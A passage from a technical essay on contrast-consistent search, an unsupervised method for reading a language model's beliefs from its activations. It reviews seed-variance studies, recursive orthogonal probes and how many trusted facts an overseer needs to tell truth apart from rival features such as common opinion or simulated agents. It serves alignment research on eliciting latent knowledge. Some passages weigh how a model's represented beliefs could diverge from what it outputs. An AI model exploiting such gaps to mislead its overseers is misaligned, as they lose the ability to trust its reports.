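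By Burns's standard of 10 bits this would be a serious problem, but Roger didn't think it had to be fatal. An overseer needs about 300 trusted facts, one for each group, to choose among the 2^300 combinations of 300 groups, and that number doesn't grow with the number of questions. Thousands of labelled examples are easy to collect on ordinary subjects. But when a group contains only facts that no person can check, trusted answers from other groups don't determine its sign, and those are the facts for which an overseer wanted a label-free method.

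### Features, parameters and effective dimension

One commenter objected that a model can't have exponentially many features, because its parameters hold a limited amount of information. The number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of parameters. In a transformer, the size of each weight matrix grows with the square of the activation dimension d, and the best number of layers grows roughly with log d, so the limit is of order d² log d.

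Even if this is right, the limit is far above the handful of features that Burns had in mind. For d = 1,024, and ignoring the unknown constant, d² log2 d is about 10 million. The limit also doesn't apply to Roger's count, because by "feature" he meant any direction with a low CCS loss. Such directions use no extra model capacity, since the probe combines features the model already has. The commenter agreed that they were talking past each other and proposed that "feature" should mean something like effective dimension, which grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. A model with 300 independent groups of facts has 300 features by that definition and 2^300 by Roger's.

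An overseer would need about 300 trusted facts whether the count is 2^300 directions or 300 effective dimensions. Neither count is compatible with 1 to 3 bits.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a single layer can hold m features, each linearly readable by a later layer, in a dimension proportional to k² log m if at most k features are active for any one input. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the dimension, so a lack of space is not a reason to expect few features. The result does not cover how many features a model has enough parameters to compute.

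The k² also matters here because a feature for some person's opinion on every subject would be active for every statement, and a large collection of such features would make k large. With 1,024 dimensions, k² exceeds the dimension once k reaches 33. The exponential figure therefore suits features that are inactive on most inputs, like Roger's groups of facts, much better than it suits thousands of complete world views represented at once.

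*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which one set of features is the right one. It writes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, with nonnegative coefficients. If the inputs include every combination of features, any other efficient dictionary needs at least twice as many entries for some inputs. In Roger's example, a natural dictionary has 2d entries, one for each fact and one for each negation. The 2^d directions that pass the consistency test are ways of reading several entries at once. Counting only dictionary entries would reduce the number from exponential to linear in d, but if the model represents truth as a combination of groups, as Roger suspected, truth wouldn't be one of the entries.

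### Simulated agents and a simple representation of truth

Farquhar and colleagues expect many rivals even without arbitrary combinations, because a capable model has to simulate other agents to predict or deal with them. An agent's beliefs obey the same consistency rules as the model's own, so adding more such rules to the loss wouldn't exclude those beliefs.

In a discussion of the paper, the team further argued that a superintelligent system might simulate other superintelligent systems, so a rival needn't be recognizable by its ignorance, as Burns had hoped the human-opinion feature would be. The system might even represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the overseer's question, since imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. The team expects models to hold very many such agents through superposition, which stores more features than there are dimensions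 by using directions that aren't quite orthogonal. Some of the agents might appear only under particular prompts.

They acknowledged that they had conceptual reasons to doubt that truth-like features are few, but no solid empirical evidence. When they tried to find cases where CCS recovered the beliefs of people with a particular political stance, they got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of the researchers still put 90 to 95 percent on the underlying hypothesis, and one put 75 percent. They also found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from other agents' knowledge. A search would then have to look for that difference, and they hadn't found a way to do it.

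Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought rival features wouldn't be a big problem if truth has a very simple representation. Reading truth off with a linear probe is much simpler than computing answers designed to look true, and he expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything in between. He thought the important question was how simple truth is to decode compared with whatever answer minimizes the model's training loss. He considered it more likely than not that truth stays simple for some time after models pass human level. Burns put the chance at 75 to 80 percent, mostly assuming that researchers may adjust the prompt or the training. Christiano was less sure why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in ordinary language so simply.

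Stricter consistency checks alone rule out fewer labelings than this suggests. For two unrelated statements, A and B, and the compound "A and B", the negation rule allows all eight labelings, and the rule for "and" leaves four, one for each combination of answers to A and B. In general, any set of answers to n logically independent facts extends to a consistent set of answers about their compounds, so logic alone leaves 2^n labelings. The checks rule out many more only if the probe is also restricted. If a model's activations for compound statements track whether those statements are actually true, it will be hard for a linear probe that is wrong about B to label "A and B" consistently with that error.

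Simplicity can do more to favour truth, as an extension of Roger's example shows. Suppose the model represents 300 facts with one coordinate each, plus a shared coordinate that is 1 for every true statement and -1 for every false one. We can measure a labeling's simplicity by the length of the shortest weight vector that puts every statement's score at least 1 from zero on the side the labeling requires. For truth, that length is about 1, because the shared coordinate supplies nearly all of each score. For a labeling that reverses half the facts, the shared coordinate doesn't help, and the length is √300, or about 17. Weight decay and short training runs both favour short weight vectors, so training would strongly favour truth over such a labeling, although the loss can approach zero for either.

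The preference is weaker for labelings close to truth. Reversing a single fact takes a length of about 2.2. If the model also has a shared coordinate for common opinion, reading opinion takes a length of about 1, the same as reading truth. In this example, preferring simplicity rules out nearly all of the 2^300 scrambled labelings but not common opinion, the rival that originally worried Burns. If the model has only the separate facts and no shared coordinate for truth, every labeling needs a length of √300, and preferring simplicity doesn't help choose between them.

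### What training favours

The number of labelings the loss permits is a poor guide to the number CCS returns. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on Chinchilla, each probe started with small random weights and took 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Their optimizer usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so no weight could move much further than 1. Labelings that require very large weights were out of reach, even without weight decay.

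Each step also changes the weight vector according to a weighted sum of the training activations. Directions in which the activations vary a lot contribute most to that sum, so the probe tends to learn prominent features first. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the result depends on such biases, which vary with the prompt, the optimizer and the model, and they see no sound argument that the biases favour knowledge. Their experiments with planted words support this conclusion, since the probes often learned the most prominent feature instead of the correct answer.

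Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, granted that latent knowledge might have a stronger signal than other truth-like features, but wanted an experiment to test this. He also pointed out that Burns and colleagues scored their probes against the correct answers rather than what the model knows. On questions where common opinion and the model's knowledge agree, high accuracy doesn't show which signal is stronger.

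## Training the same probe from different random starts

Repeating CCS training from different random starts is the most direct way to find out what it favours. If it strongly favours one labeling, nearly every run should end with that labeling, even if the loss permits many others.

### Where chance enters a training run

Each run starts from random weights. The original code by Burns and colleagues draws a random vector, scales it to length one, and uses it as the untrained probe. The seed determines this vector.

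The random start hardly matters for a linear probe trained on labels with a standard loss and weight decay, because there is a single best set of weights and every run that lasts long enough reaches it. The CCS loss never has just one good solution, because reversing a probe leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. A probe with all weights at zero lies halfway between a good probe and its reverse and has a loss of 0.25, so training has to end up on one side or the other. Which side doesn't matter, because researchers ignore the sign when they compare directions. But the loss may have other low points where the probe gives different answers, and then the start helps determine which feature the probe tracks.

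Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This is a sensible way to get one good probe without labels, but it hides differences between runs that matter for counting candidates. Suppose half of all runs find truth, the other half find a rival feature, and truth has a slightly lower loss. The best of ten runs then tracks truth unless all ten miss it, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts. Anyone who repeated the whole procedure would get truth almost every time and conclude that there was only one candidate. If the rival had the slightly lower loss, the procedure would select the rival just as consistently.

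Errors in the first public code can also affect replications. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists a missing sigmoid, wrong indentation in the training loop (since fixed) and a faulty line in the probe's setup. Without the sigmoid, the loss compares raw scores instead of probabilities. The code also left out variance normalization by default, which according to the list matters a lot with even slight regularization. Roger used a modified version and advised others not to work from the original code. A seed study that uses the original code may measure the effects of these errors as well as the effect of the random start.

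### How large a cosine chance would produce

Two random directions rarely have a cosine of exactly zero. In d dimensions, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d and an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)). These are 0.031 and 0.025 for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions, and 0.016 and 0.012 for GPT-J's 4,096. A cosine of 0.4, Roger's example of a large cosine, is therefore 13 standard deviations from zero in the smaller space and 26 in the larger one. In the smaller space, two random directions would have a cosine that far from zero about once in 10^40 attempts.

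This baseline makes agreement between trained probes look more impressive than it is. Training favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, so trained probes may all end up in a small part of the space. If they ended up in the same 20 dimensions but were otherwise unrelated, about 7 percent of pairs would have an absolute cosine of at least 0.4, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 would reach 0.84. The figure of 20 is only illustrative, but it shows why 0.4 is weak evidence that two runs found the same feature and 0.84 is strong evidence.

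### Ten and twenty runs compared by direction

Roger ran CCS with ten random seeds on one dataset at a time and compared the resulting directions. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90 percent accurate. Where CCS was accurate, he found that it always returned roughly the same direction, with cosines he called "pretty big". On GPT-J, CCS was accurate only on the IMDB film reviews.

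Fry, Fallows and colleagues, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, included harder cases. They trained 20 CCS probes per dataset on three models, with 600 contrast pairs for training and 400 for testing. UnifiedQA T5-Large, one of the three, has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. In the encoder, the average cosine between CCS probes was 0.84, compared with 0.02 between CCS probes and random directions. The average conceals large differences between datasets:

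| Dataset | Task | Cosine between CCS probes | CCS accuracy | Untrained probes | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 0.93 | 92.0% | 79.1% | 93.0% |
| Amazon | Is a product review positive? | 0.96 | 94.4% | 73.4% | 94.7% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.81 | 52.3% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| AG News | What is a news story about? | 0.51 | 52.8% | 51.5% | 95.0% |
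| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.97 | 51.8% | 53.7% | 70.5% |

RTE has the most stable direction of the five datasets, yet its probe is barely more accurate than chance. On BoolQ, training also leads to a fairly consistent direction, but that direction is less accurate than the average random one. The activations contained the information needed to do better, since their top principal component reached 78 percent accuracy. Agreement between seeds therefore shows that training tends to converge on a particular direction, but not that this direction represents truth.

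In the decoder, the same method on BoolQ had an average cosine of 0.99 and an accuracy of 98 percent. The encoder probe was more confident than the decoder probe but far less accurate. This is a problem for choosing probes by lowest loss, because the loss rewards confidence. Burns and colleagues chose between encoder and decoder this way, and in their larger version of UnifiedQA the encoder had the lower loss.

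The other models differed widely. DeBERTa's average cosine was 0.86, but GPT-Neo's was 0.53, with a low of 0.30 on Amazon reviews. CCS was about 55 percent accurate on GPT-Neo, slightly below the 56 percent for untrained probes, so there was no sign of a truth feature for the runs to converge on.

### What an untrained probe already knows

Agreement between trained probes is less informative if untrained probes are already fairly accurate. Roger's untrained probes averaged 75 percent accuracy on the easy datasets.

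Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent is a large improvement because it cuts the errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled a narrow test in which they scored close to chance. Results from Fry and colleagues support both men, since random probes averaged 79 percent on film reviews in the UnifiedQA encoder and 81 percent in DeBERTa, but about 52 percent on AG News in the UnifiedQA encoder.

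Two untrained probes that are each 75 percent accurate and make unrelated errors agree on 62.5 percent of questions, even if their directions are almost perpendicular. Researchers need this baseline when comparing trained probes' answers, just as they need chance cosines when comparing directions.

### Thirty runs compared by accuracy

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They reported the spread in accuracy instead of the cosine. These are their results for activations at the answer word:

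| Dataset | Mean ± standard deviation | Lowest run | Median run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDB | 87 ± 0 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 | 86 | 90 |
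| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 | 55 | 68 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 | 50 | 61 |

The paper reports the means and the ranges in separate tables, which can't describe the same runs. On EntailmentBank, for example, the mean is 79 percent but the lowest run is 84 percent. Apart from EntailmentBank, the same datasets are stable in both tables.

On the first three datasets, accuracy alone is enough to count candidates. Two probes that are each 99 percent accurate can disagree on at most 2 percent of questions, so all 30 runs gave nearly the same answers, even if their directions differed. CCS therefore found one candidate by the standard of functional equivalence. But common opinion and truth hardly differ on questions such as which country a city is in, so we can't tell from these datasets whether the runs tracked truth, common opinion, or a mixture of the two.

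By contrast, accuracy varied widely between runs on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. At least half the runs scored between 86 and 90 percent, but the worst scored 49 percent, which is about chance. A probe with 90 percent accuracy must disagree with that one on at least 41 percent of questions. Measuring at the full stop after the answer word, instead of at the word itself, raised the mean accuracy to 85 percent and cut the standard deviation to 6 points, so the questions alone don't explain the instability.

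Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one part of the loss, on five datasets where full CCS is stable. With the consistency loss alone, mean accuracy fell to 60–70 percent and the standard deviation rose to 6–14 points. With the confidence loss alone, mean accuracy was 81–100 percent, with standard deviations of 0–9 points.

They attribute this to how much the activations vary along each direction. Where the activations hardly vary, both members of a pair get probabilities near 0.5, which sum to about one whether or not the direction tracks truth. There are many such directions, and a run trained with only the consistency loss can end at almost any of them. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards the few directions with large variation. CCS is therefore stable more because of salience than because of the negation rule. Thirty matching runs are good evidence that one feature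 stands out, but many other features could still obey the rule.

### Why runs differ

A run may fail by stopping too early or settling in a poor local minimum. The resulting probe doesn't satisfy the consistency requirement, so it isn't a candidate. Its loss should be clearly higher than that of other runs on the same data, so choosing the lowest-loss run fixes the problem. This may have happened on EntailmentBank at the full stop. The least accurate run scored 48 percent, the median 93 and the highest 94, so at least half the runs were within a point of one another while at least one was no better than chance. But the same pattern would appear if the inaccurate runs had found another feature with an equally low loss, so we can't tell from the accuracies alone which happened.

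Runs can also produce probes that point in different directions but give the same answers. With 600 contrast pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the centred training activations span at most 1,198 dimensions. Probes can differ in the other 2,898 without changing any training answer, and training can leave part of the random start unchanged there. On new questions, that part adds some noise to the scores. A lower cosine between probes then reflects their different starts, so all the runs count as one candidate.

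Finally, the runs may have found different features, in which case each run has a low loss on new questions and the runs disagree systematically. COPA is a likely example. The best CCS run reached 68 percent accuracy, close to the 70 percent of the direction that probably tracks truth, while other runs were near chance and could have found a direction for pleasant and unpleasant outcomes instead. Schouten and Bloem connect instability across their datasets to eigenvalues that show several contrasting features instead of one, and Farquhar and colleagues saw runs split between the truth and the opinion of a character they had put in the prompt.

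An average cosine can't distinguish between these causes. The value of 0.51 on AG News could mean that the 20 probes are scattered around one common direction, with every pair about 59 degrees apart, or that they form two tight groups at right angles to each other. If 13 probes shared one direction and seven shared the other, 99 of the 190 pairs would have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.52. The first case suggests one candidate with noisy directions, while the second might be two candidates. Listing all 190 cosines would distinguish these cases, but the probes' answers would still be needed to show whether the two groups were functionally different.

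Of the three studies, only Schouten and Bloem's provides enough information to separate the possible causes of differences between runs, and only on some datasets. The accuracy gap on SNLI shows that the different directions don't all give the same answers, and the COPA examples point to a feature that likely competes with truth. The studies by Roger and by Fry and colleagues show how closely the directions agree, but not whether the remaining differences matter. Settling this would require recording every run's test loss and comparing the runs' answers question by question.

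### Seed studies on newer models

There appears to be no comparable study of CCS on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on how directions and answers vary between seeds comes from much older and weaker models.

The nearest label-free result comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024. With the original CCS settings, the paper reports accuracies of 67.0 ± 0.001 on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, 63.0 ± 0.001 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 53.0 ± 0.003 on judging which of two replies is better. It doesn't give the unit of the spread. On 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so 0.001 is probably a fraction, equal to 0.1 points. The spread is tiny in either unit, but if the original settings included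 keeping the best of ten runs, we would expect a tiny spread even if single runs varied a lot. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also tested CCS on Llama 3.1 and included untrained probes as a standard baseline, as Roger had recommended.

Labels fix a probe's target, so recent work on probes trained with labels gives a rough idea of how much spread to expect from causes other than a switch to another target. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, reports standard deviations from 0 to 6.4 percentage points over three seeds on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares 100 seeds for each probe design. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss instead of the median one lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, while changing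 the design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. The 14 points on SNLI are more than twice the largest standard deviation in the syntax study, though the models and tasks are too different for a close comparison.

Wen and colleagues also varied the start of their own label-free method, internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. Starting from eight randomly labelled examples, it adds and revises labels so that the model can predict each one from the rest, while enforcing simple consistency rules. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variance. Starting with only wrong labels caused a moderate drop. The search mostly recovered, even though many wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions and an all-wrong start therefore pushes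 it towards something like common opinion. But when they gave every example a random label at the start, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

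## Twenty orthogonal probes: recursive contrast-consistent search

Repeating CCS from new random starts mainly shows which direction training tends to find. To find other directions that would also work, a researcher has to search again among directions orthogonal to the first. Nora Belrose suggested doing this repeatedly, and Fabien Roger tried it in 2023 in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. The method, which he called recursive CCS, produced twenty probes in a row with similar accuracy. Burns and colleagues had not checked whether their probe was unique, and Burns replied that they had never claimed it was. Burns and Roger disagreed about how many different features the twenty probes tracked.

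### How the search works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary CCS probe and record its direction d1, scaled to length one.
2. Train a second probe whose weight vector w must satisfy w·d1 = 0, and record its direction d2.
3. Train a third probe with w·d1 = 0 and w·d2 = 0, and continue in the same way, so that each new direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones.
4. Measure the accuracy of every probe.

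A researcher can change the activations, by replacing each x with x - (x·d1)d1, instead of constraining the probe. The new vectors have no component along d1, so a later probe's weight along d1 cannot affect its answers.

Orthogonal probes can pick up the same fact, because a model can encode one fact in many numbers at once, as the horizontal and vertical probes in the two-coordinate example show. Roger describes orthogonal probes as using completely different information, but different numbers don't have to carry different information. Burns's original rule of looking for decorrelated features would have ruled out the vertical probe, because the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.8.

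Recursive CCS has a forerunner that uses labels, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues developed it in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove unwanted information, such as gender, from word vectors. They train a linear classifier to predict gender, remove its direction from every vector, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. They prove that the directions found this way are orthogonal. Accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

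INLP uses the same labels in every round, so every direction it finds predicts the same labeling to some degree. A long list of orthogonal directions can therefore come from a single property. CCS has no labels to fix its target, so a similar list might come from one feature or several.

### Twenty rounds on two models

Roger used the 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, which was further trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. He took activations from the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder and the last layer of GPT-J. As in his seed comparison, he used ten seeds and only datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90 percent accurate.

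For the main result, he trained each probe on all of a model's datasets together. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed through a quirk of one dataset, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with a separate probe for each dataset.

Average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered CCS accuracy from 92 to 91 percent. Roger concluded that at least twenty orthogonal directions were good candidates for the model's beliefs, that ordinary CCS finds only one of them, and that choosing the right one might be hard.

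Roger stopped after twenty probes, while they were still accurate, so the number reflects how long he searched. Ravfogel and colleagues continued until their classifiers failed, and in one experiment they trained 300. Twenty directions take up 2 percent of the 1,024 dimensions in UnifiedQA's activations and half a percent of the 4,096 in GPT-J's, so a longer search might well have found more.

Roger also reports accuracy for each round, but a candidate has to satisfy the consistency requirement. He says the probes have low loss, but elsewhere in the same post he found that accurate CCS probes sometimes had a worse loss on new questions than a constant answer. Without the test loss for each round, we can't tell how many of the twenty probes would qualify as candidates.

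### Removing the line between the class means

In a companion experiment, Roger used labels to compute the difference between the mean activations of the true and false statements. After he removed the component along this direction from every activation, both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50 percent accuracy.

Both results appear in the two-coordinate example, where the diagonal is the line between the class means, (1, 1) and (-1, -1):

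| Direction removed | Accuracy of the best remaining linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Horizontal, (1, 0) | 97.7% |
| Vertical, (0, 1) | 97.7% |
| Diagonal, (1, 1) | 50% |

The table also shows that the count depends on where the search starts, even when the data and the number of features stay the same. If the first probe is horizontal, the second is vertical and the search finds two accurate directions, but if the first is diagonal, the search finds only one.

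With more dimensions, even a small error in the first direction leaves a lot of information about truth after that direction is removed. Suppose twenty numbers all track truth, each with its own noise of standard deviation 0.5. Each class mean is then √20, or about 4.5, from the origin, which is 8.9 standard deviations. A probe that points 10 degrees away from the line between the means makes almost no errors. Removing its direction leaves each mean 8.9 × sin 10°, or about 1.6, standard deviations from the boundary, so the next probe can still be 94 percent accurate. Training does little to correct the 10-degree error because the first probe is already right about almost everything.

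Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found a similar contrast in word vectors. INLP generally needed 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender, but for two classes a single projection along the difference of the means was enough. They attribute this to the classifier INLP mainly uses, a support vector machine, which places its boundary in the widest gap between the classes. Only the points at the outer edges of the classes determine that boundary's direction, whereas every point affects the means. Removing the boundary's direction can therefore bring the edges together while leaving most of the points in each class apart.

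Gender in word vectors therefore appeared to occupy dozens of directions under one method and a single direction under another. Roger's two experiments differed in the same way for truth, and he concluded that CCS directions are unsuitable for experiments that try to remove truth from a model, because too much of it remains. Burns agreed, and added that probes trained with labels probably weren't suitable either.

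### Burns's two clusters

Burns liked the recursive experiment but didn't think it showed many functionally different features. If the true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many planes can separate them. His best guess was that the twenty probes were such planes. If they divided the statements into roughly the same two groups, he would consider them equivalent for his purposes.

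Suppose this picture is right, and the noise is equally large in every direction and unrelated between directions. For a probe to be 91 percent accurate, the class means must lie 1.34 standard deviations on either side of its boundary. With twenty such orthogonal probes, each mean is at least √20 × 1.34, or 6.0, standard deviations from the midpoint. A single probe along the line between the means would then make about one error per billion statements.

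A commenter on Roger's post asked whether combining the twenty probes would improve accuracy. Roger doubted it would help much, since a probe trained with labels should already have found the best combination. Someone else replied that averaging often helps on new data when the errors are uncorrelated. If Roger is right, and the probe trained with labels is far from perfect, the twenty probes must be making many of the same mistakes, so the simple version of Burns's picture can't be correct. But shared mistakes would support his conclusion even more directly, since probes that are wrong about the same statements give nearly the same answers, perhaps because the model itself is wrong about those statements.

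Burns also thought the companion experiment suggested that there was only one truth-like feature in the functional sense. To find its direction without labels, he proposed running CCS, using its answers to sort the statements into two groups, and taking the difference between the groups' means.

In the two-coordinate example, sorting statements by the horizontal probe's answers gives two groups whose means differ by about (2.02, 1.91). The direction of this difference is less than 2 degrees from the diagonal, while the horizontal probe is 45 degrees from it. Removing that direction leaves the best linear probe only 53 percent accurate. Because the few wrongly sorted statements hardly move the means, an accurate but poorly aligned probe is enough to find a much better direction.

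### Mennen's explanation from the covariance

Roger had also argued that intrinsic redundancy in the data doesn't explain why recursive CCS succeeds, since removing one direction eliminates all the information a linear probe can use. Alex Mennen objected with a variant of the two-coordinate example, in which n numbers each equal the same quantity plus a little noise of their own. Any one number is enough to estimate the quantity closely, so the data are highly redundant. Yet subtracting the average from every number removes nearly all the information about the quantity.

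Roger accepted that his definition of redundancy had been narrow. He had wanted to rule out that truth is spread so widely that no single direction could remove it. Mennen replied that this would be a matter of nonlinearity, and gave an example. Let x and y be independent standard normal variables, and let the feature be x² + y², which averages 2. Knowing x improves the estimate to x² + 1. If we then remove x, y predicts the feature exactly as well as x did, so the second probe performs as well as the first but captures a different part of the feature. We therefore can't conclude from the fall from 92 to 91 percent alone that the second CCS probe repeats the first.

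Mennen suggests removing Σw instead of w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For linear features, this leaves only directions u whose scores u·x are uncorrelated with w·x, because the covariance between the two scores is u·Σw, which is zero when u is orthogonal to Σw.

This also explains why the difference of the means works. Suppose a linear score matches the labels exactly, with 1 for true statements and -1 for false ones. Then Σw is the covariance between the activations and the labels. If half the statements are true, this is:

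Σw = (mean of true activations - mean of false activations) / 2

Mennen's direction then runs between the class means. Removing it makes every remaining linear score uncorrelated with the labels, even if no linear score matched them to begin with. This holds for any dataset and any labels, including labels from coin flips. Another commenter got the same effect with artificial random data and suggested it might be a fact about linear algebra rather than about language models. Roger agreed that nothing in it was specific to neural networks.

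But he pointed out that removing the difference between the means doesn't always reduce accuracy to chance. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe datasets in which a few outliers pull the mean of a class away from most of its points. After the projection, the classes have equal means, but a linear classifier can still separate most of their points. So the fall to 50 percent on UnifiedQA and GPT-J is some evidence about how their activations are distributed.

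Mennen also disagreed that CCS fails to find the best direction. If the training examples are (1, 1) for true and (-1, -1) for false, a probe that reads only the first number has the same loss as one that averages both. CCS searches for a direction that classifies statements, and its loss does not reward a direction whose removal would make other classifiers fail.

### One removable direction and two features

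The companion experiment is weaker evidence for a single feature than Burns suggested. We can see this by applying it to data with two features. The first number represents truth and the second represents common opinion, each as 1 or -1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. As in the earlier comparison, the features agree on 95.6 percent of the questions.

The mean true activation is (1, 0.91) and the mean false one is (-1, -0.91). Removing the direction that connects them leaves the best linear truth probe about 53 percent accurate, which is hard to distinguish from Roger's result. But most of the information that separates truth from opinion remains. Along the remaining direction, questions on which truth and opinion agree are centred near zero, while the misconceptions are centred almost three standard deviations from zero on either side.

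Sorting the statements by common opinion instead gives nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.996. One direction can account for almost all the linear information about truth because it combines truth with common opinion. Burns's method for improving a CCS direction would find roughly this combination whether the initial CCS direction tracked truth or opinion.

The same example contains an outlier effect. Without the noise, a linear probe is still 95.6 percent accurate after the removal, because the misconceptions have pulled the class means slightly away from the bulk of the statements. This small displacement hardly helps the probe when the noise is present.

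### Testing the twenty-bit claim

Roger argued that choosing among the candidates takes at least 20 bits. Picking one of the twenty directions would take only about 4.3 bits (log2 20), but he also found that combining two recursive CCS probes often gives another good candidate, with low loss and high accuracy once its scale and offset are adjusted. If a combination can include or exclude each of the twenty directions, there are 2^20 combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

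He mentions the evidence for this in a footnote. He tested the combinations with older code and left the results out of the post, but offered to reproduce them if anyone was interested. The bigger problem is that low loss and high accuracy don't show whether the combinations give different answers, and an overseer only needs to choose between them if they sometimes disagree.

Suppose each number in the twenty-number example has its own probe, and we form every combination by adding up some of their scores. There are 1,048,575 non-empty combinations. A sum of k scores has its class means 2√k standard deviations from the boundary, so any combination of four or more probes makes less than one error in 30,000 statements. Only 1,350 combinations have fewer than four members. The rest, more than a million, give almost identical answers. By Roger's counting, choosing among them takes 20 bits, but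 an overseer who accepts any of them needs only the one fact that fixes the sign.

Roger's other argument for a very large count, which builds 2^d directions from independent facts, doesn't have this problem. Reversing a weight in that construction reverses the answer about a particular fact, so every direction gives a different labeling. In the 20-bit argument, the weights are 0 or 1 and each probe is already right about most of the same questions, so adding two probes will usually produce a third that is also right about most of them.

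The number of bits also depends on how many rounds the search runs. If Roger had run fifty rounds and the probes had stayed accurate, the same reasoning would have given 50 bits.

If the combinations tracked different things, needing 20 bits to choose among them would be a serious but manageable difficulty. Twenty trusted facts would be enough if each eliminated half the remaining candidates, but such facts are hard to find because the candidates are so accurate. If the average combination is 91 percent accurate, a randomly chosen question eliminates 9 percent of the candidates on average and supplies at most 0.44 bits. An overseer would need at least 46 such questions to collect 20 bits, and more if many of the questions eliminated the same candidates.

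### Measuring agreement between rounds

The published accuracies leave room for both interpretations. A probe that is 92 percent accurate and one that is 91 percent accurate can agree on anywhere from 83 to 99 percent of questions. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 84 percent. These are the patterns we would expect in three simple cases:

| | Same errors | Unrelated random errors | Different features |
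|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the first two probes | Up to 99% | About 84% | 83% to 99% |
| Accuracy of all twenty averaged | About 91% | Close to 100% | Depends on the features |
| Disagreements predictable from the question | Too few to matter | No | Yes |
| Functionally different candidates | One | One | Several |

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would save all twenty probes, discard those with a test loss above 0.2, and group the rest by their answers to new questions, noting where they differ. A random sample of, say, 1,000 combinations would test the 20-bit claim, which is wrong if nearly all of them give similar answers.

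Roger's datasets may be too easy for this test. On film reviews, for example, the correct answer, the usual human answer and the model's own answer are mostly the same, so the twenty probes could agree completely there and still differ on harder questions.

Nobody appears to have published these agreement rates for recursive CCS, and the closest later experiments use labels. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) followed Roger in training a second probe orthogonal to the first. They probed single attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, in the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA. The second probe did better than chance, and they inferred that truth lies in a subspace instead of a single direction. But a second probe can do far better than chance even when the class means differ along only one line, as the vertical probe does in the two-coordinate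 example.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Truth Forest*, come closer to measuring agreement. They trained five probes on one attention head of the same model, with a penalty that pushed the probes' directions towards being orthogonal. They then tested which true answers each probe recognized in TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. For each pair of probes, they divided the number of answers both recognized by the number at least one recognized. Pairs closer to orthogonal generally overlapped less, and the researchers concluded that the probes capture complementary features of truth.

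The overlap has to be compared with a baseline before it can support that conclusion. If two probes each identify 80 percent of the true answers and their misses are unrelated, the overlap is 0.64/0.96, or 67 percent. If the second probe identifies only 50 percent, all of which the first also identifies, the overlap is 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 percent. So a weak probe that adds nothing new can overlap less with the first probe than a strong one with independent errors. This may have happened in *Truth Forest*, where later probes tended to be less accurate. The measure also ignores false answers that the probes label as true.

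Chen and colleagues also plotted the answers by their scores on the five probes. The answers that only one probe recognized formed distinct clusters. But the scores determine which probe recognizes an answer, so some clustering would appear even if the disagreements were noise. A stronger test would check, without using the scores, whether the answers in each cluster share a topic or type of misconception.

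## Principal components and eigenvalues of contrast pairs

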